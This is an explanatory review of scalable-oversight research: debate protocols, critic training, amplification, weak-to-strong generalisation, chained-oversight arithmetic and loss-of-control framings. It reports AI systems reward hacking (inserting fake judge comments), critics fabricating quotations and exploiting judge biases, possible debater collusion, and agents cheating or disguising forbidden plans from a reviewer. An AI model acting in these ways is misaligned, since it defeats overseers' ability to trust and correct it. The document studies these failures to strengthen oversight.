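Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, requires A to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. B can challenge any step, and the judge examines only that step. A could not use the trick with the large number, because it would have to write out a check of every possible factor. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge makes few judgements. The drawback is that the argument can be long. A programmer AI, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

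Prover-estimator debate keeps arguments short by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover must then choose one of these claims and challenge its probability as too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, but only if it named the right direction.

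Suppose exactly one of the prover's ten ranges contains a factor, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of being free of factors and that one of them certainly contains a factor. The prover's overall claim then has a probability of zero, although each part is probably true. The prover can win only by finding a range for which 90% is badly wrong, which it cannot do. If it picks a range at random and divides it into ten again, the estimator can give each part 99%, which leaves the prover even less to gain. An argument whose flaw neither side can locate therefore fails, whereas it would probably have succeeded under the original rules.

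An honest prover can win only if it can answer all the smaller claims it makes. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A 5% doubt about each study then creates at most a 20% doubt about what the majority found. But if a plan requires all ten of its steps to succeed, a 5% doubt about each creates up to a 50% doubt about the plan. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem caused by its definition of stability.

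If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could rule out many long-term plans. For example, a strategy to close fifteen warehouses may depend on the port leases, the haulage firm and the sales forecast all working out. The AI could make its case more stable by adding alternatives, such as a second haulier, at some cost to the company.

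The estimator also has to do more work than the prover. In the proof, the estimator's effort grows about eightfold with each additional claim at a given level, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

### Experiments up to 2024

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early experiments. Critiques written by AI helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), though the critics sometimes invented problems. The results for debate were mixed. In 2022, it did not help people answer questions about a story, but later studies found gains when only the debaters could read the story, so some of the benefit came from quoting evidence that the judge lacked. The gains were smaller when Kenton and others let judges see everything the debaters could in 2024. *Training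 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that such training made judges more accurate, again on questions about stories.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provided the first evidence that debate can limit reward hacking during training. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

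In the debate version, the model in training wrote a solution as the proposer and argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers compared this with training without a critic, and with training on the true answers as a rough upper limit.

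| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. This result comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers.

The results after the peak are more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no true answers cannot see the peak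 and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms, because the judge was biased towards length, and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

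Even in short criticisms, the critic used tricks such as bold type, capital letters and insisting that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but it rarely did by the end because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some of this, since they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt, though they had hoped for more substance and less rhetoric.

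The researchers then weakened the judge by making it answer without reasoning first and keep its verdict under 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply brought the proposer's accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the stronger judge, although the proposer also used its reply to shout back. A second turn can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge.

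Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. If so, rewarding cheating on a few training problems could affect an AI's behaviour on many others.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with their critic. Their experiment, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training went on.

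Training with a critic can improve the proposer's answers even as the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive three times as much reward on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. But a company that used the same judge to decide which solutions to trust would reject 70% of the correct ones.

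### When a judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested critics without training any models, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and gets no reply.

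They scored judges by averaging how well they identified correct answers and how well they identified wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
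| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges but made no significant difference to the other two. The third judge's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave it simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is the error that matters most in training, because it teaches an AI to repeat that answer.

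Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. Second, the judge had to check what the critic said. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, as the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

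Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues' June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. A company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It would need problems with known answers, on which it could compare the critic with the judge and see whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

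Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a single independent criticism may be able to replace a debate with less work. This is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' result for replies, which concerned an AI in training and a judge they had deliberately weakened.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with a total of 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements,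 read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and chose again.

In the experiment where people judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. When a single AI adviser replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Debate clearly corrected some misconceptions, but the result does not show that people who had read one did better than guessing, which would give 50%. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for which the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

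People did better when the researchers combined their answers. When each person's vote counted in proportion to their confidence, groups' accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people didn't help. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. The grocery directors could therefore vote separately after a debate, and investigate further if few of them were confident.

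Most AI judges gained little. When the researchers gave them no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant change) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models had little to gain because they already knew the facts. In another test, the researchers instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs, which gave them more to correct, but only some models improved.

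In panels of seven copies of the same AI model, outnumbered judges were also more likely to give up a correct answer than to adopt one. Those who were right gave up the correct answer in 16.5% of cases, while those who were wrong adopted it in only 8.6%. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. A company that replaces its human judges with many copies of one AI may get less protection than it would expect from that many judges.

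### True statements can still steer a judge

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict with accurate statements can influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate. In that design, a debater reports a probability for each step of its argument, and the rules tolerate small errors because human judgement is noisy. A debater can therefore shift every report slightly in a chosen direction without losing. These shifts convey information about something the judge never asked about, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

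In the debate about the lease, both sides might quote only real clauses and the board might reach the right answer. But if debater B kept choosing passages that made the landlord look dishonest, the board might turn against that port for reasons it had never examined. That choice of passages could serve the AI's own aims.

Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing debater also look for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but requires more work from the judge. Their model measures how much information the debate conveys, not how far real people would change their minds.

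### Small gaps, checkable answers and long plans

The capability gap in these experiments was often modest. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve 66.7% of the new mathematics problems by itself, only eight percentage points below the best accuracy achieved with debate training. The gap was much larger in the logic puzzles, where one judge could solve just an eighth of the problems and still benefited. But each puzzle comes with worked examples, so a judge that could not find the rule itself can still check whether a proposed rule fits them.

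This is evidence against the third premise of the comprehension argument, that an overseer cannot foresee the important effects of a superior planner's best plans. An overseer who would not have noticed a flaw can recognise it once a critic points it out. It is less clear how far below the debaters' level a judge can be and still benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that, for AI judges, debate may work best when the capability gap is neither very small nor very large. A judge close to the debaters' level has little to learn from them, and one far below it cannot evaluate what they say.

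A long-term plan creates difficulties that none of the three studies tested. Every question in those studies had a correct answer at the time of the verdict, even if the judge did not know it. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. When the grocery directors ask whether trade through the ports will double by year eight, the answer depends on events that have not happened yet. A critic could show that the forecast relies on an unusually good year, or that similar forecasts have usually been wrong, and this might improve the directors' judgement considerably. But the debate cannot produce a fact that settles the question, as the debate about the lease did.

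Long plans also consist of many actions. For an AI that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action during training. That works badly if the harm comes from a combination of steps. The three money-saving changes that made the grocery company dependent on its AI might each look acceptable in its own debate. The critic would need to be able to argue about the whole sequence, and the directors would have to judge a prediction about where the sequence leads.

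The debaters must also try to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two AI systems that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a system is misaligned enough to collude. Even without collusion, two copies of one AI are likely to have the same blind spots. For example, a debate about air conditioning in 1930 would not have mentioned the ozone layer if neither debater had thought of it.

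Researchers could test debate on old business plans. Two AI systems would argue about a strategy that a company adopted in 2010, before judges who did not know how it turned out, and the researchers would compare the verdicts with the results. The debaters might know the outcome from their training data, which would give them the kind of foresight that the capability-gap argument attributes to superior planners. The rules would have to prevent them from telling the judges what happened.

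## Chains of overseers: using each AI to check the next

A judge far less able than two debaters may gain little from listening to them. Developers could avoid this problem by never asking an overseer to judge a system much more able than itself. People would first check an AI that is slightly better than they are at some task. Once they trusted it, it would help them check a slightly better AI, which would then help with the next. If every check is reliable, people might eventually be able to trust a system that no person could have judged directly. Researchers call this nested oversight, or bootstrapping.

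### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a chain of overseers for questions too large for one person.

1. A person divides a hard question into easier ones.
2. Several copies of the current AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
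3. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved AI, which can handle harder questions.

At first the AI answers at random and the person does all the work. Later the person mainly coordinates copies of the AI. The AI always learns from the team of person and copies, which is slightly better than the AI alone, and the team improves whenever the AI does.

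One of their examples, comparing two designs for a public transport system, has the same difficulty as the grocery company's ten-year strategy. Developers could train an AI to imitate human judgement, which may be poor, or to predict long-term results, which take ten years to appear. With amplification, a person would ask copies of the AI about construction costs, likely passengers and neighbourhoods that each design serves badly, and the copies could divide those questions further. The grocery directors could similarly ask one copy what comparable port leases have cost and another how competitors reacted to past closures.

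The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the AI to do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the AI can still learn from them. But a good answer may depend on many others, such as 243 simple answers when a question is split into three at each of five levels. If each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all are right is only 78%, although some mistakes may not affect the conclusion.

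Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question rather than tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions in place of a person, so the experiments do not show whether people can divide up real questions.

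*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a chain in which agents are trained on ratings instead of model answers. People train a first agent, A₁, on their own ratings. A₁ then helps them rate the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps them rate a third. If A₂ is learning to write novels, for example, A₁ might summarise the plot and check the grammar, so that people can rate a book without reading all of it. Each helper's job must be easier than the job it helps people judge. The helpers must also cover every aspect of the work, because training can push any unassessed aspect in any direction. People do a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain grows.

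*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification with an extra safeguard, in which the person and the copies also inspect the AI itself whenever training changes it.

Leike and colleagues compared the case for trusting the last agent to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent produces an aligned successor, then all the agents are aligned. The comparison works only if errors don't build up along the chain, a question they left open. A proof loses no certainty from one step to the next, but if each check works 99% of the time, the chance that fifty checks all work is about 60%.

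### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested a single link of such a chain, using a small AI model in place of a human overseer. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model nearly always did better than the small one, rather than just learning to copy it, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They attributed this to the larger model already knowing a good deal about the task, so that the labels only had to bring that knowledge out.

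They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The results depended on the task. On a set of language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded them for being confident in their own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% with teachers closer to their own size. Students did worst on reward modelling, which much of AI training depends on, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

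Burns and colleagues also tried a chain with two intermediate-sized models between the teacher and the largest student. This clearly helped in chess, but in preliminary experiments it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Smaller steps address gaps that are too large, but reward modelling went badly even when the gap was small.

The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for future systems to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students. The students had also seen examples of human-level work in their training data, and no such examples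 of superhuman work exist.

Later research has mostly identified conditions for the result to hold. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must do well on new cases, its confidence must match its accuracy, and the student's training must stop before it learns the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. It proposes that the student learn when to trust its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most studies have assumed clean data, whereas real teachers often have systematic biases.

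The most serious risk in a chain of overseers is that a misaligned teacher passes on its misalignment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns of this but does not test it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how likely a whole chain is to hold. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a more able system that tries to evade it. Both players have an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is O and the other system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

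1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

Each rating applies to one role in one game, so an AI can be better at evading oversight than at providing it. Engels and colleagues model how these ratings depend on general ability. Below some level of general ability, an AI cannot play the game at all, and its rating stays flat. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line with general ability until it plays as well as anyone can, and then stays flat again. They saw all three stages in a simple counting game, where the strongest models found the winning strategy.

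The slope of the line is the amount of skill an AI gains for each extra point of general ability. Suppose the slope is 1 for both roles, and a company wants to use a trusted AI to oversee one that is 400 points more able. It can do this in one step, or it can use the trusted AI to oversee a system 200 points more able and then use that system to oversee the final one. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

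The result depends on which side would have the advantage if both were equally able. In the last two columns, the overseer has a head start of 400 or 800 points in the game.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

With no advantage, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success. Each of the two steps is easier than the single large one but still succeeds only 24% of the time, and both have to succeed. With a 400-point advantage, each overseer in the two-step chain is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. A third step makes each game easier again, but not by enough to offset the extra chance of failure.

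Small steps are therefore not enough to pass trust up the chain. The overseer also needs an advantage over an equally able opponent, which it might have if hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. Even then there is a best number of steps, and Engels and colleagues proved that it approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10)/400 as the advantage grows. That is about 2.3 steps for a 400-point gap and 11.5 for a 2,000-point gap.

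A reliable chain requires each overseer to have a very large advantage over the AI it checks. For four steps to all succeed 99% of the time, each must succeed about 99.75% of the time, which requires a lead of about 1,040 points in the game. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators expect a reactor core to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

### Four oversight games

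Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another to find out what the lines look like in practice. In the first, a group of players tries to identify a secret opponent among them. In the second, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In the third, an overseer tries to notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In the fourth, a role-play, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a company's control.

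They then used the fitted lines to estimate the best chance of success across a 400-point gap, with as many steps as worked best.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Faults in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a player who acted at random would almost never win the others.

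The slopes are more encouraging than these percentages. More able models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge, and in the hidden-opponent game they improved more at detecting deception than at deceiving. In the game with code, however, more able models were more likely to succeed in planting a fault, while overseers improved only slowly. This was mainly because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, as they were no better than weaker models at hiding a working fault.

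The percentages are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The models listed in their blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, have ratings between 1,103 and 1,377. A 400-point gap is wider than that entire range, so the estimates assume that the lines stay straight well beyond the data and never reach the upper plateau.

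The games are also simple, and the models tried to evade oversight only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues tested single links, not a working chain. In a real chain, an overseer that wins has caught one attempt at deception. The company then has to turn the system it caught into an overseer it can trust, and none of the games tests whether the company can do this.

A company would have to repeat the process with every new generation of AI. If each round fails with probability p, rounds take place at intervals of τ, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, then the chance of still being in control falls by half every

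τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Engels and colleagues call this the control half-life. With a new AI every six months and a 1% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 34 years; with a 10% chance, it is a little over three years. The formula keeps the chance of failure constant, although better methods could lower it and a growing capability gap could raise it. It also treats every failure as permanent, so it would be too pessimistic for mistakes that people can find and reverse.

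### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the chances together assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chain's chance of success is higher than the product. For example, two steps that each succeed 76% of the time will both succeed 57.7% of the time if they are independent, but 76% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

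Shared weaknesses are more harmful within a step, because an overseer is likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. If two checkers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of bad plans, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same plan with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of bad plans and their errors are independent, 1% of bad plans get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% get past both. With a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing and 10% get through.

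AI models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than chance. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

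Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they shared. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. A chain of overseers relies on weaker systems to judge stronger ones, so this second bias would penalise the stronger system for what it does better. A judge that checks the reasoning instead of comparing answers might avoid some of this.

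In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. In a separate test of weak-to-strong training, student models gained less from teacher models that resembled them. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

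Small steps between the models in a chain keep each capability gap small, but neighbouring models from one developer, with similar size and training, are the most likely to share blind spots. To reduce this risk, a company could use overseers from different developers, as it might hire outside auditors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that remedy, pairing models from different families, on 15 openly available models that had to tell true statements from false ones. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used another method to read the verdicts.

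The formula shows why the benefit was small. For checkers that each miss 10% of bad plans, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. A company choosing a second overseer should therefore care more about accuracy than about where the model comes from.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much independent information as two. Using different types of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges built specifically to make decisions, and found that the two types made many of the same errors.

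Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the test does not detect their shared mistake.

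### Safety assessments that are wrong without sabotage

Some plans for aligning superhuman AI depend on a chain of AI systems that do research. Bowkis and colleagues describe one in which each generation of AI helps people work out how to align the next. The AI and the people together produce an overall safety assessment, with an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. If that probability is low enough, the company deploys the new system, which helps to assess its successor.

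Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every AI in the chain were trying to help. They set aside the more obvious danger that one of the AI researchers sabotages the work.

1. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI real opportunities to cause harm, so they rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what those proxies show about the AI's real behaviour is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is often systematically wrong. So is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.
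3. Training on human judgements therefore produces AI researchers that make systematic errors, especially errors that human reviewers don't notice.
4. A company may deploy a dangerous system before later experiments expose the mistake.
5. The company could therefore have a persuasive safety assessment for a system that is not safe.

People also make mistakes in alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Some would be mistakes that people wouldn't think of. In one of their examples, a system is being tested for hidden aims, and an AI gives a file a name that reveals the test to that system. Reviewers would also have far more work to read, and they might not understand some of the arguments. Comprehension audits could reveal this lack of understanding but not fix it.

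Combining evidence can be very hard even when each study is sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI has hidden aims, and ten independent studies each halve the odds. The probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems form their aims, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. The probability of hidden aims is then about 5%, or fifty times as high, and checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the error.

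A company could ask its AI to select a few important studies, which would make the connections between them easier to see. But then the company would have to trust the AI to judge which studies matter.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, and neither is ready. Developers could train AI researchers on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But developers can't confirm that the skill has carried over without judging the harder task. The other solution is scalable oversight, such as debate or amplification, which breaks a hard question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy, and current methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may share a flaw.

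The same problem could affect research measures. In an experiment by Wen and others (2026) that Bowkis and colleagues cite, AI agents worked to improve the performance gap recovered, a measure that people had designed. If AI agents start to invent the measures too, a flaw in one would affect all later work that tries to improve results on it.

The argument shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Its weakest point is the comparison with people, because nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of equal difficulty. To find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and seeing which review methods find them. They also suggest having AI agents continue real projects from the projects' early notes, so that researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with the known results.

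### What automated researchers have achieved

Three months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) showed how much AI can already do when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document.

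Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from several public tests. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Separate audits, in which an AI held longer conversations with the retrained models, confirmed nearly all of the improvements. The failures did not disappear; in two sycophancy comparisons, for example, the full team closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

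Using several tests was essential. As Goodhart's law would predict, when agents worked to improve their score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to the others.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They think people could choose the tests, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

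In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the agents did not seem to need expert guidance on these tasks.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. The model that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents it was checking, and the true rate could be higher.

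One experiment resembled a real link in a chain of overseers. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

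This is good evidence that a weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but less convincing evidence that it can be trusted to judge the result. Sonnet 5 didn't have to decide what counted as aligned, because people had chosen the ten failures and a separate audit measured them. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the stronger model's score on that audit, so the final score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

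The study does not refute Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because tests for them already existed, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. The agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to test for, and a more capable AI may fail in new ways. How far the two results conflict depends on how much of alignment consists of known, measurable failures, which neither study measures.

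Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test. Some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each test would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. A longer chain of overseers also would not make the results of a ten-year strategy arrive sooner.

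## From failed oversight to loss of control: the wider literature

Suppose the grocery company's directors can no longer tell their AI's good strategies from its bad ones, so they approve them all. Oversight has failed, but the company may still prosper, because most of the strategies may be sensible and the directors can drop any that lose money. For the directors to lose control of the company, the AI must also pursue something they do not want and be able to achieve it, and they must find out too late to reverse the result.

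Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each such step needs its own evidence. They compare what AI systems can do with people's means of governing them, and point out that a widening gap between the two does not prove that control is inadequate or that a catastrophe will follow, because safeguards may have margin to spare. Even a gap that is not widening may already be unsafe.

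The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for this: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, they tend to use those capabilities to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Weak oversight makes each condition harder to notice but does not by itself cause any of them.

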